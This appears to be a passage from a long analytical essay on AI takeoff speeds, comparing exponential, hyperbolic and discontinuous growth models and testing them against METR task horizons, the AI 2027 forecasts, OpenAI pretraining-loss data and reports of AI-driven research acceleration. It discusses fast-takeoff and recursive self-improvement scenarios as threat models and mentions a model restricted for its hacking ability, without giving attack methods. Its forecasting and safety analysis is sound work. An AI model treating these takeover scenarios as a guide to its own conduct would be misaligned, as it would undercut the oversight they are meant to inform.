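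More people can influence a gradual change than a sudden one, but each has less control. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, predicts that a gradual takeoff would leave time for tests and for governments to get involved. Many companies and states would shape the outcome, and none would be in charge of it. A sudden takeoff would come with little warning, so people would have made most of the decisions that affected it before it began.

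In the same 1998 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that every civilisation reaches a singularity unless it destroys itself first. People's ability to choose the date doesn't support this claim, because an event that happens only when someone causes it won't happen while everyone able to cause it refrains.

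## Arguments for and against a discontinuous model

A jump could happen in several ways, but that does not make one likely. People who expect one rely on four main arguments, which are easiest to check when the premises are stated separately from the conclusion.

### An event needs a break

1. An exponential curve has no special point.
2. The singularity is an event, and it must happen at a special point.
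3. Therefore the singularity must break with the exponential trend.

Kelly's discussion of charts on The Technium supports the claim that an exponential has no special point, but he concluded that the singularity is a mirage. Anyone who accepts the claim can either expect a discontinuity or, as Kurzweil did in his reply to Kelly, stop calling the singularity an event.

The singularity could be a definite event without any discontinuity in the underlying trend. A smooth trend in technology can reach an absolute level that matters, just as a steadily rising river floods a town at the moment it tops the levee. A hyperbolic curve even has a special date of its own, when it goes to infinity.

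The argument therefore only establishes how to use a word. We can't use it to predict whether AI will depart from its trend, because none of its premises are about how AI develops.

### Other minds, other trends

1. Unenhanced human minds produced the past trends in technology.
2. A trend need not survive a change in what produces it.
3. Other minds will take over the work.
4. Therefore the past trends need not hold afterwards.

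Vinge went further and expected progress to become much faster once minds greater than human were driving it. The argument as it stands does not establish that, since a trend that need not hold could also slow down or continue unchanged. The argument still matters to forecasters because, if old data are no guide to what new minds will do, the predictive horizon lies at the takeover even if progress then continues as before.

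The best reply is that the minds behind the trends had long been enhanced by writing, schools and computers. Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Better engineering tools did not speed up Moore's law either. He added that if faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, world output jumps once but does not necessarily grow faster afterwards.

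The historical record is not smooth enough to support this reply. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden advances in past technology, found that book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. More books do not necessarily mean more knowledge, but the press, a tool for spreading ideas, did change the growth rate of something important.

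As long as people do part of the work, their pace limits overall progress, however good their tools are. Machines that replaced people would remove that limit. The history of tools is therefore good evidence about the years before machines take over research, but weak evidence about the years after. Sandberg similarly thinks that historical growth curves in general can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion.

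### Where a curve cannot continue

1. World population and output have followed curves that reach infinity at a finite date.
2. Nothing real becomes infinite.
3. Therefore a change of regime must come before that date.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette made this argument in 2001, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They did not expect an infinite population. In physics, an infinity in an equation often marks a transition, and they took theirs to signal "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime". To find the date T, they fitted the curve

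p(t) = A + B(T − t)^z

to world population since the year 0 and to American stock-market indices. They also tried curves with waves around the trend that get shorter as T approaches, each a little over a third as long as the one before.

| Data | Curve | Date T |
|---|---|---|
| World population | No waves | 2078 |
| Dow Jones index | No waves | 2068 |
| S&P index | No waves | 2067 |
| World population | With waves | 2056 (best fit) or 2079 |
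| Dow Jones index | With waves of changing frequency | 2053 |

When they repeated the population fit with a few data points added or removed, most of the dates fell within ten years of 2052.

These dates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. Without the waves, many values of T fit almost equally well. Including the waves cuts the error to about a quarter, but it also means fitting three more parameters to a short series. The fit that used only data up to 1970, which comes closest to testing whether the method can forecast, disagreed with the others. For the Dow Jones index, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of their fits because the parameters fell outside the range they considered plausible. Their preferred fit put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the index did not close above 40,000 until May 2024.

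They also offered a reason why population and the economy might share a date. Suppose that technology A and capital K feed each other:

dA/dt = bA^θK^β and dK/dt = aA^(1−α)K^α

Here a and b are positive constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Both quantities reach infinity in finite time if θ + β is greater than 1. If θ and β are both 0.6, for example, technology grows more slowly than an exponential when capital stays constant, but when capital grows too, both reach infinity in finite time. Johansen and Sornette therefore thought that no familiar kind of innovation could prevent the end of the present era, because it would only add to the growth that leads there.

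By 2001 population growth had been slowing for three decades, which seems to count against their prediction. They answered that friction and the finite size of a system always round off a singularity. Growth peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their predicted date. Because that gap is only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied, they took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun. But if faster growth means that the singularity is approaching and slower growth means that it is arriving, it is hard to think of a population figure that would have counted against the theory.

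### Must a change of regime be a jump?

Even if hyperbolic growth has to end, it need not end suddenly. Johansen and Sornette's example of a rounded-off singularity is a coin spinning down on a table, which whirls faster and faster until friction abruptly stops it. In a whirlpool, by contrast, the speed falls smoothly near the centre because friction takes over there, although the simplest formula makes the water's speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, and so infinite at the centre.

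One of the thirteen commentators on Vinge's idea remarked that a simple resistive term removes any singularity. Take the hyperbola that starts at 1 and reaches infinity in year 80, and add a ceiling of 100:

dX/dt = X²(1 − X/100)/80

In year 74, X reaches 10 and is growing by 11 per cent a year. Growth peaks at 31 per cent in year 82, when X is 50. Two and a half years later, X is 90 and growth is back to 11 per cent. People living through that decade would see growth almost triple and then fall sharply, even though the same smooth equation holds throughout.

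It is also uncertain what would follow hyperbolic growth. Johansen and Sornette considered a severe recession, a smooth transition to an economy in balance with nature, and the settlement of other planets, which might start a new acceleration towards another singularity centuries later. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population and technology speed up each other's growth while using finite resources. If the resources run out, population levels off and probably declines. If population becomes large while resources remain, hyperbolic growth gives way to double-exponential growth.

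In another model that Sandberg discusses, the output of cities rises more than in proportion to their size. Growth would reach infinity in finite time, but resources run short first, and the city collapses unless an innovation lets it start a new cycle. Bigger cities need these innovations more often. If output grows as the 1.2th power of size, a city 32 times as large has half as long between innovations. Such regime changes can therefore keep rapid growth going, but they only postpone the singularity, because the intervals between them eventually shrink to nothing.

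Ships provide a historical case in which such a date passed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed something close to a hyperbola, which pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The ship lost money, and the hyperbolic regime gave way to a stall in which, by many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

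Sandberg compares the infinity in a hyperbolic model to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops applying without discrediting it elsewhere. A hyperbola that has fitted well gives some reason to expect a change before T, but it does not show whether the change will be sudden or gradual, or whether growth will be faster or slower afterwards.

Some critics would drop the word "singularity" altogether because they see a problem with each way of using it. Taken literally, it refers to an infinity that exists only in equations. People who use it as a metaphor for a great upheaval usually cite exponential trends as evidence, but an S-curve fits those trends just as well. If people mean neither, these critics consider the word nonsense and say no observation could test claims about it.

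The trilemma is a useful objection to inferring a real catastrophe from an infinity in an equation, but it does not show that the word "singularity" is meaningless. A claim can have meaning even if present data cannot settle it, and Vinge's claim was definite enough to be wrong because he gave dates. Sandberg's examples from physics also show that an infinity that exists only in equations can mark a real transition.

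### From chimpanzees to people

1. Human brains have much the same design as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times as large.
2. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.
3. Therefore a modest change in a mind can bring an enormous gain in ability.
4. AI may go through such a change, and its abilities would then jump.

Defenders of this argument add that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but it had no comparable effect on the world. If so, several equal steps in the size of AI models might bring only ordinary improvements before one transformed everything.

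The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees mainly for making technology, doing science or building up culture. These abilities had little to do with a chimpanzee's success, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused. Evolution steadily improves the traits it selects for, while other abilities may improve suddenly as by-products. AI companies, by contrast, want useful reasoning from the start, so they would look for the simple improvements early, and a machine at the chimpanzee stage would already be worth a great deal.

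The AI Impacts survey gives this reply some support. Grace distinguishes a technology's main purpose from features that are welcome but secondary. Trends in secondary features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Progress does seem to jump more often when people are not directly trying to improve the thing measured.

But companies may not aim as directly at useful reasoning as Christiano's reply requires. They first train language models to predict text, and much of what makes the models useful comes as a by-product. To that extent, the companies resemble evolution. They may also overlook simple changes. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, another post on the same argument, thinks simple changes probably turned apes into people, and asks whether engineers would fail to find similar changes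 in AI. A company that searches constantly will find most of them while their effects are still small. But it could miss one that helps only in combination with others, and then a jump would remain possible.

### The case for a surge

Max More, another of the thirteen commentators, accepted that people would build human-level AI but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that people have always had human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. A fast machine could think through a problem sooner than one person, but a community of researchers can do the same by dividing the work. More thought that a few such machines would make little difference, and that millions would bring swift improvements but no radical break.

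More also doubted that a superintelligence, once it existed, would transform the world within weeks, because it would need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of people and organisations that work more slowly. He pointed out that companies used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

More's second doubt is now more plausible than his first. Companies can run huge numbers of copies of a trained model, and these already do part of the research that More expected to stay difficult. Institutions still take time to change, but this delays the effects of a jump in ability without preventing the jump. It also delays some effects more than others. For example, it would delay a new factory, which needs permits and construction, more than a break-in to a computer network.

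In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) based the case for continuity on competition rather than friction. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse transformative AI first. That version would change the world radically, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the full version would. The world will therefore have been changing rapidly for some time when the full version arrives. A "slow" takeoff in this sense means that AI has large effects earlier, and it may not feel slow to the people living through it.

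*Foom & Doom 1* describes the opposite view, the scenario Yudkowsky used to defend, in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Christiano's argument suggests that if such a system can run on a few machines in a basement, a cruder version should have worked earlier on a much larger cluster, and companies with large clusters would have been looking for it. This objection fails only if the decisive idea is useless in crude form, or if the companies are looking for something else.

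Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth that reaches infinity in finite time can also meet this definition. On a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 2, output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and it reaches infinity only four years after the four-year doubling ends. Every hyperbola with an exponent up to 3 also counts as slow. Someone who expects a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense may therefore still have very little time to prepare for a singularity.

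Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, compared a longer version of this test with the history of world output. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years, which looks like a fast takeoff. He did not count it as one, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and fell between 1100 and 1300. With data this rough, a plague or a bad estimate can determine the result. Output may also be the wrong measure, since a new technology can reduce measured output at first while businesses reorganise, and AI could pass a point of no return before the effect is visible in economic growth.

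### How often has technology jumped?

To find out how common jumps are, AI Impacts collected examples of apparently abrupt progress, chose a metric for each, and extrapolated the earlier data linearly or exponentially. It then measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

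Researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, spread over 20 of the trends, in which at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate happened at once. In many cases the earlier trend was too short or too noisy to make the jump convincing. Only ten events clearly put an established trend more than a century ahead. They included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. The average chance of such a jump in a given trend was 0.1 per cent per year, or about 2 per cent over twenty years. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so they regard their results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

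These figures favour continuity, but they measure jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which hides large jumps in fast-moving fields. The best explosives improved about fourfold over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons released over 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram. That was a discontinuity of about 7,000 years because the earlier trend was so slow. The same leap would equal only six and a half years of progress on a trend that doubles every seven months, as METR's task horizon did between 2019 and 2025, and would fall below the survey's ten-year threshold. AI would have to improve more than 140,000-fold in a single jump to reach that threshold. The survey found no discontinuity in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, but a very large jump could still fall below its threshold.

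A jump in one trend can also come from smooth progress in another. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes kept gaining speed and range, and the first to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone tracking the speed and range of planes could have seen this jump coming, but someone tracking only the record for crossing the Atlantic could not. Grace thinks the same was true of the first intercontinental missiles.

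Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider that a steeper trend may have begun, rather than only shifting the old one upwards.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

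A similar dispute arose over language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent" abilities, found in larger models but not in smaller ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed close to zero up to a certain model size and then rose steeply. Many readers took this as evidence that new abilities would keep appearing without warning.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, scores 0.1 per cent. With 80 per cent accuracy per digit it scores 11 per cent, and with 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. The published score can therefore seem to jump even when accuracy per digit rises smoothly.

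Later work partly restored the original claim. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Changing the score therefore does not remove every jump. All-or-nothing scoring can also be appropriate, because a calculation with one wrong digit is often useless. When a smoother measure exists, forecasters can use it to predict when the abrupt one will rise, much as they could have used the range of aeroplanes to predict the record for crossing the Atlantic.

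### A jump of seven months

In a more recent case, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared the model with its predecessors using an index that combined about fifteen benchmarks. The index mostly measures how well a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index. The evidence that it was also much better at finding flaws was less clear.

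This is a jump in skill, but a modest one in calendar time. Someone who had expected this level in November 2026 would have had to bring the date forward by seven months, to April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise called the model a "step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks, whereas this one could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days.

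A seven-month jump in capabilities can still matter a great deal to defenders. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that evaluators placed GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, level with Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. If freely available models stay on the old trend, a seven-month jump by the most capable models gives defenders about seven more months before attackers can download the same abilities. If the trend itself has steepened, defenders may have less time. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend, which fits a steeper trend better than one outlier, though two models are few to judge by.

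The index may also miss what worried people most. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin noted that no good benchmark measures the ability to discover serious unknown flaws in important software. He thought there was about an even chance that people had overstated the model's abilities. He added that a straight line on a graph does not rule out a huge jump in practical impact. If a model can complete only nine steps of a ten-step attack, the attack fails, and a small, predictable improvement may let it complete the tenth.

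### A transition nobody notices

In his 2006 essay on The Technium, Kelly argued that the deepest changes are invisible to those inside them. To a single neuron, the growth from a few cells to an alert mind would look like a slow gathering of more neurons. He argued that the people who acquired language went through a transition as great as any singularity but noticed no break. He likewise expected life in the coming century to speed up but seem ordinary, and people to recognise only afterwards that the rules had changed.

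Kelly's argument works best for slow transitions. Language probably took many generations to develop, so nobody could remember life before it. People would remember life before a transition that took two years, and they now keep records, which early speakers did not. But records help only if someone has measured the right thing, and people inside a transition may not know what to measure. The absence of reports of a break is therefore weak evidence that none is under way.

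In early 2026 a reader raised a different objection, writing that Kelly's chart argument works for smooth exponentials, but that in a phase transition the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly agreed, and admitted that he had confused the transition with the intelligence explosion supposed to cause it. He said that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before any singularity. His charts still show that nobody can date such a change from the steepness of a curve. Water cools smoothly until it freezes, and someone who had only ever seen liquid water would have no reason to expect ice from thermometer readings above zero.

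## Testing the three models on AI data

A discontinuous jump may leave no trace in earlier data. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising, but the rise shows up late in the data and is easy to confuse with noise.

### Why the curves look alike

The exponential e^(rt) and the hyperbola 1/(1 − rt) both start at 1 with growth rate r, but the hyperbola reaches infinity at t = 1/r.

| Share of the time to infinity | Exponential | Hyperbola | Hyperbola ÷ exponential |
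|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| 77% | 2.16 | 4.35 | 2.01 |
| 90% | 2.46 | 10.0 | 4.07 |

Halfway to the date when the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite, the exponential and hyperbolic curves differ by 21 per cent. They differ by a factor of two only after about 77 per cent of the time to that date has passed. Weaker feedback makes them separate more slowly. If the feedback exponent φ is 1.5 instead of 2, they differ by only 8 per cent at the date in the second row of the table.

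### Does the fitted date move?

Fitting a hyperbola repeatedly makes the curves easier to tell apart. A hyperbola with φ = 2 that matches today's level and slope has its singularity 1/r years ahead, where r is today's growth rate.

If growth is exponential, r is constant and the fitted date is always 1/r years away. For a technology that doubles every two years, a fit in 2026 gives late 2028 and a fit in 2036 gives late 2038. If growth is hyperbolic, r rises just fast enough to keep the fitted date the same.

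The speed at which the date recedes also gives an estimate of φ. The fitted date is t + 1/r, and under the growth equation dX/dt = gX^φ the rate r rises by (φ − 1)r² a year. Differentiating shows that the date recedes by

2 − φ

years per year. It recedes by a full year when φ is 1, by six months when φ is 1.5, and not at all when φ is 2. On an S-curve it recedes by more than a year per year, because growth is slowing. On the double exponential from the second section, whose growth rate doubles every decade, it at first recedes by about 0.8 years per year.

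This test doesn't identify jumps. If growth is exponential before a jump, the fitted date recedes by one year each year until the jump happens. A jump in level doesn't move the date afterwards either, because the growth rate stays the same. A jump in the growth rate brings the date closer once, after which it recedes again. Two measurements, one on each side of such a jump, could look like evidence for a hyperbola, so the test needs at least three.

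### METR's task horizon

METR's task horizon is the longest-running series available for the test. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing skilled people. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The task horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

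By this measure, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A hyperbola with φ = 2 and a doubling time of 196 days at the start of 2025 would have reached infinity that October. The measured time horizon remained finite, so the feedback is either weaker than φ = 2 implies or absent.

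Yearly figures allow a rough estimate of φ. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If these held in the middle of each year, the fitted date receded by nearly ten months in a year, from late March 2025 to mid-January 2026, which gives a φ of about 1.2. Growth with this exponent is faster than exponential and would reach infinity in early 2028.

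The estimate is fragile, however. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, with a confidence interval from 129 to 211, and both of Greenblatt's figures lie within that interval. Changing the tasks also changed the doubling time since 2024, from 109 days with the older set to 89 with the newer one. METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line.

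Newer models ought to provide a sharper test, but their time horizons are the hardest to measure. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate. If a hyperbola and an exponential start at the same value and growth rate, the hyperbola is 5.5 times higher only after 93 per cent of the time it takes to reach infinity. With a starting doubling time of 131 days, it would then be about two weeks from infinity.

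In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon equally doesn't affect the fitted date, which depends only on the growth rate. But an error of that size would shift the date at which horizons reach a given level by about five months if they double every four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

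The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025. Their horizons grew at least as fast afterwards, even though difficulty rises more steeply beyond 30 minutes, which suggests that the underlying ability was improving faster.

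METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

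### A hyperbola that seemed to fit better

In August 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential. The user's formula for the horizon H was

H = C / (T − t)^q

which solves the growth equation with φ = 1 + 1/q. The fitted date T was in November 2025 for q = 1, in May 2026 for q = 2, and on 15 November 2026 for q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday.

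Another user, gjm, read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting to logarithms keeps proportional errors small, so the exponential follows the early, short horizons closely but may miss the recent, long ones by hours. The code then compared the two curves by their errors in hours, which put the exponential at a disadvantage.

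When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. When gjm used logarithms for both, the hyperbola did much worse. The first user checked this, agreed and corrected the post. All three dates have since passed.

In the original results, the fit kept improving as q rose, up to q = 40, which corresponds to a φ of 1.025. The formula approaches an exponential as q grows, so these results already suggested that the best-fitting hyperbola was close to the exponential it was meant to replace.

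Even the corrected comparison doesn't favour an exponential over every alternative. According to gjm, a double exponential fits about equally well and looks almost the same, and an S-curve with more adjustable parameters has a smaller error. The double exponential predicts much faster future growth, and the S-curve much slower.

### Five measures, one date

Pedersen's half-joking *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) looked for a finite date for the singularity in five measures: scores on the knowledge test MMLU, the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, the intervals between major model releases, the share of code that GitHub's Copilot writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. It fitted the curve k/(T − t) + c to each, trying many values of the date T.

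For four of the five measures, the fit kept improving as T moved later, so the best-fitting date was the latest one searched. A hyperbola that goes to infinity only in the distant future is nearly a straight line over a few years, and straight lines fit these data best. Only the count of papers had a best-fitting date within the search range, in 2034. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerated.

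The method is a good safeguard against inferring a singularity date from data that contain none, but the conclusion about machines doesn't follow. MMLU scores and shares of code can't exceed 100 per cent, so neither measure could ever show a singularity. The Copilot data had only two points. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so the straight line for that measure represents exponential growth.

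The one finite date doesn't show that the number of papers is growing hyperbolically either, because Pedersen compared hyperbolas with straight lines but not with exponentials. An exponential also curves upwards, and a hyperbola fitted to it will reach infinity at some finite date. To find out which curve the papers follow, someone would have to repeat the fit in later years and see whether the date moves beyond 2034.

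### Acceleration as an assumption

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built faster-than-exponential growth into its forecasts from the start. It gave about 40 per cent probability to an exponential trend in task horizons and about as much to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The forecasts started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability and a first doubling of 4.5 months. On the superexponential trend, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, which corresponds to a φ of about 1.15 in the growth equation.

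They had several reasons for this choice. They thought one-month and two-month tasks differ less in the skills they require than one-day and two-day tasks do. METR's data also showed faster growth in 2024 and 2025. Finally, an AI that can do anything people can do has no limit on the length of the tasks it can complete, so if such an AI arrives at a finite date, its horizon must eventually exceed any exponential curve.

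A computational physicist who studied the code in 2025 objected that the assumption largely determined the answer. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon that would count as superhuman. Changing the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder. The forecasters also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10 per cent figure, although a later version corrected that.

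The objection is sound and applies to every hyperbola. As in Roodman's model without shocks, the time to infinity depends only on φ and the present growth rate, not on the level, so the forecast is only as reliable as the evidence for φ. Fithian's results count against the argument about skills, since beyond 30 minutes the difficulty for AI rises by about the same amount with each doubling of human time. The argument from an AI with no longest task is stronger, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. As Ord warned, an infinite horizon would not mean infinite ability.

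Early data did not support the steep line in *AI 2027*. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter compared GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes with the four hours shown on the scenario's chart for the end of 2025. The horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months to reach four hours. In METR's revised figures, the 50 per cent horizon rose only about 1.5-fold between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the leading model in November 2025.

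This was evidence against one particular curve rather than against acceleration in general. Starting from a 15-minute horizon in April 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve gives a horizon of about 12 hours in December 2026, and an exponential gives about 5.5 hours. The uncertainty in METR's measurement of a single AI model is larger than the difference between the two.

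The group now relies less on task horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential. The forecasters prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work. Their model still has a second source of acceleration, because AI that automates research speeds up further progress.

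### The break in OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of series, which tracks pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which developers train a language model to predict text, before it learns to follow instructions or solve problems. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track this loss and base shared safety standards on it.

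*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the breakpoint and about 17 per cent a year after it.

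A steady trend does not fit this record. A jump in the growth rate fits it well, but a model made of two straight lines with a break between them assumes such a jump, and would also produce a break when fitted to a smoothly steepening curve.

A single hyperbola fits poorly, assuming that ability grows exponentially whenever loss falls in a straight line. To be seven times as steep on average after February 2026 as in the three years before, the hyperbola would have to reach infinity in early December 2026, about three weeks after the newest released model. This holds for every φ above 1. Loss can't follow such a curve to the end, because it can't fall below zero. A double exponential could produce the same change of slope if the growth rate doubled every six or seven months.

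The steep fall in loss may also have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the earlier flat stretch was the anomaly, and the recent rate is better compared with the average over the whole period, a fall of about 0.047 a year. The recent rate is a little over three times that average, but seven times the earlier slope. On this account, the steep fall should also end once OpenAI has caught up.

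Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The next few models should help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, the slope will flatten again. If the growth rate has jumped, loss will keep falling by roughly 0.156 a year for a while. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should steepen further.

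### One step or the start of a curve?

In November 2026 METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

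In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist offered a competing interpretation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). This interpretation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company's progress followed a roughly straight line before the change and a steeper one after it.

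If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speed-up, something else must have caused OpenAI's, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough to do so. A simpler explanation is that both companies made the same one-off improvement in training, a year apart. That would be a jump in the growth rate without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* partly supports this explanation. It finds an acceleration on three of four measures and dates it to the arrival of reasoning models. The exception is a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a kind of work recent training has not concentrated on.

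Straight lines fitted to a few noisy points can't exclude a gentle curve, and feedback might be starting now even if it played no part in 2024. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found strong evidence in the METR report that AI will soon automate AI research. He found only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate on its own until it produces superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. In the terms used here, an absolute level looks closer, but we don't know much more about φ than before.

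### Have the forecast dates moved?

Changes in forecasters' predicted dates provide another check on the models. On a steady exponential, or on a hyperbola whose parameters are known, the predicted date for reaching a fixed level of ability should stay the same. A date that keeps moving later suggests that the forecaster overestimated growth or expected an event with the same chance of happening every year. A date that keeps moving earlier suggests that growth has been faster than the forecaster's model allowed.

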